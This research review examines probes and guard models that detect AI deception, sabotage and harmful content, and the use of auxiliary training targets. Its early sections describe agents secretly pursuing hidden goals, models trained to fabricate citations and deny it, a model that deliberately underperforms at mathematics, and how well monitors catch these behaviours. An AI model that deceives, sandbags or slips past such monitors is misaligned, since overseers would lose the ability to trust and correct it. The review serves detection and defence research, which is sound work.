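Many studies that train probes on "diverse" behaviour use one label for varied examples rather than several labels. If a lie about geography, a false report of a tool call and a bluff in a game are all labelled "false", they all train the same weights. Training on one can therefore improve or worsen detection of the others, even in a linear probe.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest dataset of this kind, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Its only label is whether the model's last reply contains a statement the model believes to be false. Most transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. Both the earlier answer and this reply can be honest or deceptive, and the dataset includes all four combinations. A probe therefore can't succeed by recognising the word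 "yes" or by judging only the earlier answer.

They then tested whether the probes could detect sabotage, which was not a training target. An agent worked on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". They counted a step as suspicious if the scores suggested that "no" was a lie. A probe with a single target can therefore cover a new behaviour if the developer writes a suitable question.

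On two sets of sabotage scenarios, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, while the best monitors that read the agent's actions as text reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the test data, so recall could be lower in practice.

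They also tested eight models that had received other training to pursue a hidden goal, such as fabricating citations, and to deny having it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from denials of goals the models did not have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms in mathematics. The last score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Comparing the model's own probabilities for admitting and denying the goal worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

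More transcripts helped throughout the range tested, from about 3,000 to 153,000. Every training set drew equally on all 28 sources, so the experiment did not measure the effect of adding more varied data.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, varied the style of the examples instead. The probes learned to distinguish answers that Google's Gemma 3 models gave under honest and deceptive system prompts. One probe had only plain answers to learn from. Another also had answers in four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic). Kumar tested both on four other styles:

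| Unseen style | 4B model, plain only | 4B model, styles added | 27B model, plain only | 27B model, styles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The added styles raised the mean by about 0.06 on both models, almost entirely because of the Shakespearean and sarcastic answers. The second probe also had more training examples, which may explain part of the gain.

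Kumar's summary makes the effect look much larger by contrasting the 0.983 with a "collapse" to 0.485 on the 27-billion-parameter model. The probe that scored 0.485 used layer 27, but the table compares probes at layer 34, where the one trained only on plain answers already averaged about 0.92 over all eight styles. The choice of layer therefore seems to have mattered far more than the added styles.

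It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. The probes scored these examples as high as the real lies, so they probably detect the instruction to deceive.

### Whether kinds of deception share a direction

Sharing parameters between behaviours is useful only if the model represents them in related ways. One test is to train a probe on one behaviour and apply it to another. Kumar did this with three kinds of deception: lies that a system prompt requests, lies told in a role-play, and answers that contradict what the model otherwise appears to believe. These are the AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model:

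| Trained on | Tested on requested lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Some of Kumar's scores suggest that the kinds of deception have related representations and that a universal probe may be possible, although Kumar concludes that they are unrelated and that such a probe is impossible. An AUROC of 0.15 is far from chance, and reversing the probe's sign would give 0.85, so the direction learned from requested lies does carry information about contradicted beliefs. Combining the two datasets under one label would make them conflict, but a low-rank probe with a separate multiplier for each kind of deception could use the same direction with opposite signs.

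This may still be a quirk of the datasets, for example if answer length or tone correlates with deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 on the same test, with no reversal. Scores near 0.5, such as those for role-play in the table, indicate no usable overlap in either direction.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found similar variety in a different way. They trained probes on the same simple facts but varied the pair of system prompts, contrasting honesty with, for example, concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. On ten test sets, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best prompt pair for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they picked each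 pair from 23 candidates by its score on that same test set.

A probe trained on labelled examples from the test set's own source reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten test sets. A linear probe can therefore detect almost all of these kinds of deception if it has labels for the kind being tested. Detecting a kind without labels is harder, and an auxiliary target could help only if the model represents the labelled and unlabelled kinds similarly.

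Bajwa and Poesio's results point to a practical obstacle for joint probes, which is that different behaviours can be easiest to detect at different layers. They trained each probe separately and chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data:

| Behaviour | Chosen layer, of 32 | Best AUROC, familiar data | Best AUROC, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 |
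| High stakes | 20 | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.976 | 0.879 |

A joint probe at a single layer would have to use a layer that isn't the best one for every behaviour. This might reduce performance only slightly here, since deception probes scored at least 0.996 in cross-validation at every layer from 11 to 20. The best way of combining tokens also differed between behaviours. The last token worked best for sycophancy because the replies followed a template and differed mainly at the end. Probes that used the whole conversation did better for high-stakes situations.

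The two scores for deception on unfamiliar data show how much results depend on the test's similarity to the training data. The score of 0.992 comes from 54 examples in which, as in training, only the system prompt separates honest from deceptive answers. The lower score comes from 742 role-play examples in which the answers themselves differ. Because two tests of the same behaviour can give such different scores, a developer would need several unfamiliar test sets to tell whether an auxiliary target had helped.

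### Combining separate probes for agents

Developers can use several labels without joint training by combining the outputs of separate probes into one verdict. *SafeSwitch* (2025) does this to detect harmful replies, with one probe for whether the request is unsafe and another for whether the model will comply. *AgentDecept* does the same with three deception probes, and its results show that combining probes can have drawbacks.

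Natural examples of concealment and equivocation are rare, so Zhang and colleagues had a language model write more from 12 templates. The probes did not use the activations of the agents under test. Instead, the researchers ran the finished transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and took the activations from there. On real transcripts from Google's Gemini models, the results were:

| Detector | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
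|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three probes | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe detects 7 runs when the permitted false-positive rate is 1% and 21 when it is 2%. With so few runs, the 56.8% recall at the 2% rate has a standard error of about 8 points.

Adding the other two probes made detection worse at every threshold. At a 2% false alarm rate, the falsification probe alone caught 21 runs, while the combination caught only 14, even though it had two more to find. If each probe had kept its own 2% threshold, the combination would have caught at least the same 21. Its thresholds must therefore have been stricter, presumably to keep the overall false alarm rate at 2%.

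Concealment looks like a good candidate for joint training because it has few examples and is related to a behaviour that has many. But this test could not show whether joint training works, because all but two of the deceptive runs were cases of falsification.

### A subspace shared across languages

Low-rank sharing has worked for one label in many languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied why models often answer harmful requests in languages with little training data. On average, three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages but 43.9% in six low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Khmer.

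They built a classifier for harmful requests from the ten widely used languages:

1. For each language, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. This gives one harmfulness direction per language.
2. They stacked the ten directions in a matrix and used singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding a matrix's main directions, to extract ten perpendicular ones.
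3. They described each request by its ten coordinates along these directions and trained a logistic regression on the coordinates.

The classifier has ten weights instead of several thousand, so it can be trained on few examples. But ten perpendicular directions can represent all ten original ones exactly, so the method does not force the languages to share anything. Keeping only three or four directions would force them to share.

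Harmful and harmless requests remained easy to separate in most of the other languages, including many in which the models rarely refused. Scores were lower overall in these languages, so the threshold needed adjusting. One or two examples of each class in the new language were often enough to do this. For Gemma 2, a classifier adjusted with examples from one low-resource language had an average F1 of 91 both on that language and on the others. For Llama 3.1, the average was 80 on that language and 63 on the others.

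The additional directions did not always help. On two other multilingual benchmarks, the best classifier for Gemma and Qwen used a single direction pooled from all ten languages and one example of each class from the target language. For Gemma, it classified 93% of requests correctly on one benchmark and 90% on the other, weighting both classes equally.

A developer could apply the same construction to behaviours, for example with one direction each for falsification, concealment and sycophancy. This would test sharing between targets if the developer kept fewer directions than there are behaviours.

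### Token labels in ShieldHead

No published study appears to have compared probes trained jointly on several behaviours with probes trained separately for each behaviour on the same data. The closest study is *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which adds a finer label for a single behaviour. ShieldHead is a small multi-layer network that takes activations from a chatbot's last layer and classifies the text so far as safe or unsafe. Xuan and colleagues trained it on the exchanges in WildGuard's data that include a reply, where each request and each reply is labelled as a whole.

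The auxiliary target was whether each token is unsafe. One network with a single output predicts both targets, since its prediction at the last token of a reply is also its prediction for the whole reply. The separability argument therefore does not apply, and training on the token labels can change the prediction for the reply.

Nobody had labelled the tokens, so each began with the label of its whole text. This is a poor label for a word such as "the" in a harmful reply. To correct it, the program kept an average activation vector for "safe" and another for "unsafe", built from the tokens it was most confident about. It then gradually shifted each token's label towards the class whose average was more similar. The average F1 scores were:

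| Training | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text labels only | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Whole-text labels and uncorrected token labels | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Whole-text labels and corrected token labels | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Corrected token labels only | 73.7 | 77.6 |

Uncorrected token labels made the detector slightly worse, and corrected ones improved it by 1.4 points on requests and 1.7 on replies. All versions were trained on the same exchanges, and the token labels involved no new human judgement. If the gain is real, it must come from training the network at more positions in each text and from the assumption that tokens with similar activations should have similar labels.

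The gain is small enough to doubt. Xuan and colleagues give one score per version, and the full version's scores do not match those of any of the five chatbots in their main comparison. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which they used to test networks of different sizes, matches the full version's 78.1 on requests but scores only 79.7 on replies, which is lower by more than the gain. Increasing the network from one layer to five raised F1 by 4.7 points on requests and 5.0 on replies, more than the token labels did.

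## Transfer to tasks, languages and formats absent from training

Operators often use a guard model on material that its training set did not cover, such as a new kind of attack, another language or agent logs. Developers who train on many tasks at once often hope the extra tasks will make the guard more reliable on such material. Whether the extra tasks help depends on what is new about the material.

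### Three kinds of transfer

Suppose a developer trains a guard on English chats to judge whether a reply is harmful. Using it on English replies from a different chatbot requires transfer to new data, because the target is the same and only the texts differ. Using it to detect whether a reply reveals personal information, for which it had no training labels, requires transfer to a new target. Using it to judge harm in Korean chats or agent logs requires transfer to a new language or format, but the target stays the same.

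A detector transfers to new data only if its features still indicate harm outside the training sets. Transfer to a new target also requires the detector to take the question it should answer as part of its input, because a detector with one fixed head per target has no output for a question it wasn't trained on. Transfer to a new language or format requires the encoder to produce similar features for the same harm when the words differ or when the harm is spread over many tool calls.

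Good results on one kind of transfer don't reliably predict good results on another. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested guards on conversations that gradually become harmful. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.996 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on ones written by people. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.997 on the human-written conversations, but when *UniGuard* applied the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to the agent logs in ATBench, its F1 was 9.8 out of 100.

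Detection rates can fall just as far when the target is new. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that Llama Guard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests, which it was built to detect, but only 27.4% of attacks hidden in material that a model reads, such as emails.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

A strict way to test transfer to new data is to leave an entire dataset out of training. Fomin did this with linear probes for malicious requests, using 18 public datasets. AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The gap was between 8 and 17 points for each of four language models.

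One possible reason for the gap is that six of the datasets contain only malicious requests and five contain only harmless ones. A separate classifier identified a request's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so a probe could do well just by recognising each dataset's style. Fomin does not claim that this causes the gap, because removing the most suspicious features barely changed the score.

A guard that reads text could pick up the same stylistic cues. An auxiliary target would counteract them only if its labels vary within each dataset. If a developer adds a dataset that contains only severe attacks, the dataset's style predicts both the severity label and the harm label.

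Some detectors perform almost as well on types of attack left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Each test left one of four attack families out of training, and the detector caught 99.98% of the omitted family on average, with no false alarms. However, the target is narrow, and the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the detector only had to distinguish attacks from a familiar kind of harmless text.

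### Seven tasks in one model

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to cover many safety tasks with one model in *INSTRUCTSAFETY*. They combined 39 human-labelled datasets, with about 845,000 training examples, and fine-tuned Google's Flan-T5 on seven tasks. The model had to decide whether a text is safe, list its problems, say whether it has one named problem, choose the safer of several texts, name the group under attack, mark the unsafe words and explain what is wrong. Each input contains an instruction and a text, so a user can ask a new question without adding an output head.

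The single-task baseline was a set of models, each trained on one dataset. On data similar to its training data, the joint model performed about as well as these models, according to a chart without exact figures. Joint training therefore did little harm, but it did not clearly improve any task.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions on 10, 20 and 30 randomly chosen datasets. Accuracy on HateCheck, a hate-speech test with many harmless sentences that contain alarming words, generally rose with the number of datasets. But HateCheck measures only whether a detector recognises hateful text, and 32 of the 39 datasets cover the closely related task of judging whether a text is safe. A random set of ten would include about eight of these, so adding datasets also added many more examples of the main target. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the other six tasks helped.

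The target in a second test is closer to being new. The task was to detect whether a chatbot's reply had a particular problem, such as ignoring a risk or giving expert advice without the authority to do so. The largest version scored an average F1 of 83.0, compared with 58.2 before the safety training and 83.5 for a specialised model. Zhang and colleagues put "zero-shot" in quotation marks here because they had trained the model on other tasks using the same dataset. One of these was listing a text's problems, which may have taught the model the same distinctions.

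The starting model also affected this result. Flan-T5 had already learned to follow instructions on many general tasks, while plain T5 had not. After the same safety training, the 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 scored 81.1 on this test, and plain T5 of the same size scored 71.8. With 11 billion parameters, both scored 83.0.

### Moderation tasks held out of training

In *STAND-Guard*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested transfer to new targets more directly. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 20 moderation tasks with about 175,000 examples, and included a written definition of the unwanted content in every input. They then tested it on dozens of tasks from other datasets, including detecting sexism, irony and swearing.

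On 38 English yes/no tasks, Mistral's average F1 rose from 40.0 before tuning to 57.7 after tuning. Wang and colleagues counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, so some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. A rule that flags every text would average about 50 on the same tasks, because many of the test sets are at least half harmful. The tuned model beats this rule by only about 8 points.

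F1 fell on seven of the 38 tasks. It dropped from 60.9 to 17.9 on one test of obscenity, and from 45.4 to 16.3 on one of threats. In six of the seven test sets, about half the texts are harmful, so flagging every text would give an F1 of about 67. Fine-tuning may simply have made the model flag too few texts, since fewer than one text in ten was harmful in 12 of the 20 training tasks.

There was no single-task baseline, but two versions with fewer training tasks come close to a leave-one-task-out test. One had no data on hate and offensive language, and the other had none of the developers' private data. These are the F1 scores:

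| Test | Untuned Mistral | Without hate data | Without private data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful language, BeaverTails | 25.4 | 57.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Hate, private data | 64.2 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 82.7 |
| Any harm, SafeRLHF | 49.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| Average of 19 tasks | 33.6 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 68.0 |

Even when trained without hate data, the model detected hate much better than the untuned Mistral. Wang and colleagues conclude that unrelated tasks can help with hate detection. But the remaining tasks included a related one, since SafeRLHF's general harm label also covers hateful replies. Learning the answer format would have helped as well.

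The third row is the most relevant to a harm detector. Adding the hate data raised F1 for harm in general by 2.7 points, and adding the private data by 2.5. The test has 66,088 items, so the choice of test examples cannot explain these gains. However, the reduced versions also had fewer texts to learn from, and Wang and colleagues report only one run of each. They write that the full model matched or beat both reduced versions on every task, but F1 for child abuse was 4.2 points higher without the hate data. That test has only about 27 harmful examples, so the difference may be noise.

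### From chats to agent logs

Agent logs are a hard test for guards that learned from chats, because every step may look harmless on its own. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, applied several guards to AgentHazard, a set of computer tasks that lead agents into unsafe behaviour. They then trained the same guards on about 7,300 new tasks' worth of threats, using logs from an agent program called OpenClaw. With GPT-5.5 running the agent, the published percentages correspond to a test of 195 unsafe runs and 68 harmless ones:

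| Guard | Unsafe runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| The same, after training on agent logs | 178 | 26 | 89.2 |
| Llama Guard, 8 billion parameters | 7 | 4 | 6.8 |
| The same, after training on agent logs | 181 | 32 | 88.7 |
| A rule that flags every run | 195 | 68 | 85.2 |

The original guards missed nearly all unsafe runs. Training on logs greatly improved recall, but the two new guards flagged 38% and 47% of harmless runs. F1 understates this problem because three-quarters of the test runs are unsafe. An operator with mostly harmless traffic could not use either guard at these thresholds.

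Feng and colleagues got this improvement without an auxiliary target. They trained the guards only on the labels "safe" and "unsafe", although an automatic process had also given each log a risk category and a written justification. They did not test whether these additional labels would have helped.

Retraining Qwen3Guard on OpenClaw's logs also raised its accuracy on ATBench from 55.3% to 86.4%, although the training included no logs in ATBench's format. Similarly, *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) reports that training Qwen3Guard on one set of agent cases improved its performance on R-Judge, a separate benchmark. TS-Guard's results on attacks from outside its training source are also consistent with this kind of transfer.

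Training a guard on one agent program's logs does not guarantee the best results even for that program. *HazardAuditor* (2026) compares a newer guard with BraveGuard on logs from four agent programs. The newer guard was more accurate by 4.0 to 16.5 percentage points, and its lead was largest on OpenClaw, the program that had produced BraveGuard's training logs. Unfamiliar log formats therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

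### The same case in five formats

*UniGuard* is meant to make a guard's verdict independent of format. Its developers took 1,000 cases from public chat datasets and presented each in up to five formats, which they call views: a request, a reply, a longer conversation, the log of one agent, and the log of several agents working together. A language model wrote the conversations and logs. The developers then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model on the resulting data.

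The training loss has three parts:

L = classification loss + 0.3 × matching loss + calibration loss

The classification loss is the usual penalty for a wrong "safe" or "unsafe" verdict. The matching loss ties the views together by rewarding the encoder for giving similar representations to views of the same case that have the same label. For a view i and a matching view p, it is

−ln( e^(sᵢₚ/0.07) / Σₐ e^(sᵢₐ/0.07) ),

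where s is the cosine similarity between two representations and the sum covers the matching and non-matching views in the same training batch. Suppose a request has a similarity of 0.8 to its matching agent log and 0.6 to each of two logs from other cases. The loss is then 0.11. If all three similarities were 0.8, it would be 1.10, so training pushes the unrelated logs away.

In effect, the auxiliary target is the case a text comes from. The agent logs include harmless and harmful versions of the same case, but these do not count as matches for each other, so the encoder cannot minimise the loss by recognising the topic alone.

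The calibration loss compares the guard's confidence on one view with the average probability it gives the correct label on the matching views. If its confidence is 95% but that average is 70%, the loss pushes the confidence down. The loss penalizes overconfidence twice as much as underconfidence of the same size.

The developers tested the guard on ATBench and on two benchmarks that ask whether behaviour breaks a written policy. The ablation gives these F1 scores:

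| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before fine-tuning | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Classification and calibration | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| Classification and matching | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| All three | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

Ordinary training on the new views accounts for 32 of the 45 points gained. The developers credit the matching loss with 20.5 points, but they compare against a version with calibration and no matching, which does worse than classification alone. Adding the matching loss to plain classification gains 13.5 points on the same texts, which is still a large effect. On chats, average F1 fell by only 0.35 points over eight tests.

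The guard had not seen ATBench's log format in training, but nearly half of its training examples were single-agent logs and almost another quarter were multi-agent logs. Removing the single-agent logs lowered F1 on ATBench by 4.1 points, and removing the multi-agent logs lowered it by 3.3. The developers did not remove both at once, so the ablation does not show whether a guard could learn to judge agents from chats alone.

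The F1 scores are also hard to interpret. In the version of ATBench that Feng and colleagues used, a general language model flagged almost every run and got an F1 of 66.3, although only 49.6% of its verdicts were correct. If the version in *UniGuard* is similarly balanced, the F1 of 66.4 reported there could come largely from flagging many more runs. False-positive rates would show whether it does, but the main results include only F1 and calibration error.

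### Auxiliary tasks across languages

Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022), in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, tested whether training on other tasks could help a hate-speech detector work in a language for which it had no hate-speech labels. They used tweets about immigrants and women in English, Spanish and Italian. The detector learned to detect hate speech from 1,618 tweets in one language, and also learned an auxiliary task in all three that might connect the languages.

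The auxiliary tasks were sentiment, the names of people, places and organisations, and syntax, which included parts of speech and sentence structure. The model had a shared encoder and a separate output for each task. The table shows the F1 of the single-task baseline, averaged over five runs and all language pairs, and the change from each auxiliary task:

| Topic and test language | Baseline F1 | Sentiment | Names | Syntax | Sentiment and names |
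|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, same language | 79.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Immigrants, new language | 61.6 | +1.4 | +1.5 | −3.8 | +2.5 |
| Women, same language | 81.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| Women, new language | 54.9 | −3.9 | −2.5 | −7.8 | −4.7 |

Sentiment training improved detection of hate against women in the language of the hate labels but worsened it in a new language. The reverse was true for hate against immigrants. A developer who tested only in the language of the hate labels would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about new languages for both topics.

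Montariol and colleagues attribute the difference between topics to language and culture. For example, Spanish speakers often use a slang word for "prostitute" for emphasis. A detector that has learned to treat the equivalent English word as hateful would wrongly flag harmless Spanish posts. Sentiment labels might reinforce this error, because a post with a swear word is often negative even if it attacks nobody.

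A few language pairs account for most of the effect. On the topic of women, scores fell by between 6.2 and 9.6 points for Spanish to Italian, Italian to English and English to Italian, and changed by less than one point for the other three pairs. On the topic of immigrants, scores rose by 5.1 points for Spanish to English and by an average of only 0.7 for the other five pairs. With two topics and three languages, the study shows that the sign of the effect can change, but not how to predict it.

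The effect of the labels is also hard to separate from that of the texts, because each auxiliary task gave the model more text in the new language and no control used the same text without labels. Text alone can help. When Montariol and colleagues started from a model already trained on 200 million tweets in more than 30 languages, average F1 for women in a new language rose from 54.9 to about 61 without any auxiliary task.

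### When transfer tends to succeed

Transfer was most reliable when the training data contained examples similar to those in the test. Adding examples built from PolicyGuardBench's training set to UniGuard's training data raised F1 by 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench's test set, but by only 0.4 points on DynaBench, which tests the same general skill of applying a written policy.

Starting from a more capable model also helps on held-out tasks, though the benefit may not appear on the training tasks. When Wang and colleagues repeated their training with Mixtral instead of the smaller Mistral-7B, average F1 rose from 53.3 to 57.7 on the held-out tasks but fell slightly, from 68.0 to 67.1, on the training tasks.

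A detector can miss most harm in a new language even when its alarms are nearly always correct, so its alarm threshold has to suit the new material. On Korean hate speech, 97.8% of STAND-Guard's alarms were correct, but it caught only 13.7% of hateful comments. When Wang and colleagues added ten similar labelled examples to each input, recall rose to 68.6% and precision fell only to 91.3%.

UniGuard's developers chose a confidence level above which the guard decides alone, aiming for it to handle at least 80% of cases in held-out data from the training formats. On ATBench, the guard handled 73% of cases alone when trained with a calibration loss, but only 34% when trained without one. Without the loss, an operator who had planned to send at most one case in five to human reviewers would have to send about two in three.

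## How auxiliary targets are chosen and tested

Most developers of harm detectors have chosen auxiliary targets by judgement, and few have checked whether the targets helped. Researchers working on images and general language tasks have developed ways to predict or measure how much a target helps. A developer still needs to run a controlled experiment, because any of these methods can pick a target that has no effect or makes the detector worse.

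### Choosing by judgement

A good auxiliary target depends on some of the same facts as the main target, takes little effort to label and contains information that the main label lacks. For example, whether a reply contains usable instructions is related to whether it is harmful, because such instructions often make a reply harmful. It also adds information, because they appear in harmless replies too. *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018), a study of road scenes, recommends targets that are easy to learn and take little effort to annotate, even if they seem unrelated to the main one.

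*ALOHA* (2019) tested whether auxiliary targets must add new information to improve a malware detector. Extra targets had improved the detector, but perhaps only because they left it less capacity to overfit. The researchers tried two controls, a pseudo-random target computed from each file and copies of the main label. Neither reproduced the improvement, and they concluded that an auxiliary target must carry relevant information.

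Two quantities make this idea more precise. Mutual information measures how much the auxiliary label reveals about the main one, and conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about the auxiliary label remains once the main label is known. If half of all replies are harmful, three yes/no candidates would compare as follows:

| Candidate label | Mutual information | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|
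| Copy of the harm label | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Coin flip | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Agrees with the harm label on 80% of replies, whether harmful or not | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |

*One Model to Rule them all* (2017), a thesis on language tasks, reports that these two quantities predict the usefulness of an auxiliary task much better than the entropy of its labels alone. Shuffling the labels leaves their entropy unchanged but makes them useless.

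The numbers are only a rough screen. The remaining 0.72 bits could be annotation noise, and a label that has no mutual information with harm can still help. For example, chemistry might be equally common in harmful and harmless replies, but recognising it might help a detector interpret the rest of the text.

### Predicting gains from learning curves and label distributions

*Identifying beneficial task relations for multi-task learning in deep neural networks* (Bingel and Søgaard, 2017) looks for statistics that predict whether an auxiliary task will help. Bingel and Søgaard trained small recurrent networks on ten language tasks, first separately and then in all 90 combinations of a main and an auxiliary task. The main task improved in 40 of them. A logistic regression on the best set of statistics predicted whether the main task would improve with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for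 always guessing the more common outcome.

The best predictors came from the single-task learning curves. An auxiliary task was more likely to help if the main task's loss had levelled off 20% to 30% of the way through training while the auxiliary task's loss was still falling steeply. Bingel and Søgaard speculate that the auxiliary task helps the main task escape a poor solution it got stuck in early. A developer could check for this pattern with one training run per target.

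The accuracy would probably be lower for a new kind of task, because the 90 combinations reuse the same ten tasks and the regression's training data usually included both tasks in other combinations. An attempt to predict the size of the gain was inconclusive. Bingel and Søgaard kept the single-task training settings for the joint models, and tuning these separately might change the results.

Martínez Alonso and Plank (2016), in *When is multitask learning effective?*, focused on how the auxiliary labels are distributed. They tried 22 combinations of auxiliary tasks and output layers for each of five main tasks about word meaning. Even the best combination significantly improved results on only one main task, by 1.2 F1 points. Auxiliary tasks worked best when they had few labels and those labels occurred about equally often. On four of the five main tasks, a set of 17 grammatical tags gave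 better results than a set about three times as large applied to the same texts.

By this rule, a refusal label would be a better choice than a long list of rare harm categories. But Bingel and Søgaard note that evenly distributed labels may simply be easier to learn, so the rule may reflect a target's difficulty rather than its label distribution.

The evidence conflicts on whether auxiliary tasks help when the main task has little training data. Kahse (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning for Argumentation Mining*, found them particularly useful in this case. But when Martínez Alonso and Plank reduced the main data and kept the auxiliary data constant, the auxiliary task dominated the main one. A developer with few main labels may therefore need to reduce the amount or weight of the auxiliary data.

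### Training pairs to predict larger groups

Testing every combination of auxiliary targets soon takes too much compute. A set of k candidates has 2^k subsets, including the empty one, which gives the single-task detector. Ten candidates therefore require 1,024 training runs, or 5,120 with five runs per subset.

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019), Standley, Zamir and colleagues trained networks on all 31 non-empty subsets of five image tasks. One shortcut they tried was to train networks only on single tasks and pairs, then average the pair losses to predict each task's loss in a larger group. If task A has a loss of 0.1 when trained with B and 0.6 when trained with C, its predicted loss with both is 0.35. Groups chosen from these predictions performed about as well as those chosen by training every subset.

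This shortcut is less useful for a detector with one main target. An average is never better than its best component, so the rule can never rank two auxiliary targets above the best single one. Standley and colleagues found that, with their smaller network, three of the five image tasks did best when trained with two others. The averaging rule would not have led to those groupings if each task had been the only main target.

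Their results also depended heavily on the network. The effects of pairing tasks in a small network had almost no correlation (0.08) with the effects in a larger one. The benefit of joint training also did not correlate with how well a network trained on one task could be adapted to another. A developer should therefore measure the effects on the detector they will use.

### Task affinity and gradient similarity

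Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, estimate all pairwise effects from a single training run:

1. Train one model on all the tasks together.
2. At regular intervals, try a step on the shared parameters using only task i's loss, and measure task j's loss on the same examples before and after it.
3. Record 1 − (loss after / loss before) as the affinity of i for j, then undo the step.
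4. Average the affinities over the whole run.

If a training step on the refusal target lowers the harm loss from 0.60 to 0.57, the affinity is 1 − 0.57/0.60 = 0.05. A negative affinity means the step raised the harm loss.

On nine yes/no labels for photographs of faces, the method found groups 22 times faster than the pairwise method of Standley and colleagues, and its groups performed better. It was less reliable at finding the best partner for a particular label, succeeding for two of the nine labels and choosing the worst partner for another. On average, its choices improved accuracy by 1.8% over a random partner, compared with 2.9% for the best choices. Changing the batch size or learning rate changed which groups were best.

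A positive affinity means only that a step on the auxiliary target lowers the main loss. A step on the main target might lower it more, so a positive affinity does not show that joint training beats single-task training. Fifty and colleagues also average affinities for larger groups, so their method has the same bias towards a single auxiliary target.

Gradient similarity avoids the trial steps. For a small step without momentum, the affinity is approximately

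η (gᵢ · gⱼ) / Lⱼ,

where η is the learning rate, gᵢ and gⱼ are the two gradients and Lⱼ is the main loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, a dot product of 3 and a loss of 0.60, this again gives 0.05. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients instead. It interprets −1 as working against the main task, 0 as having no effect, and 1 as learning the same features and so adding nothing. The most useful targets should then lie somewhere between 0 and 1, but the paper does not identify a best value.

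Both measures describe progress on training examples, and Mueller and colleagues found that gradient conflict is a poor predictor of accuracy on new data. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, address this by fully training some groups of tasks and fitting a model that predicts actual gains from gradient-based scores. They define the gain as the relative fall in test loss compared with single-task training, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.38 is a gain of 5%. A second model corrects the remaining errors based on which tasks are in the group.

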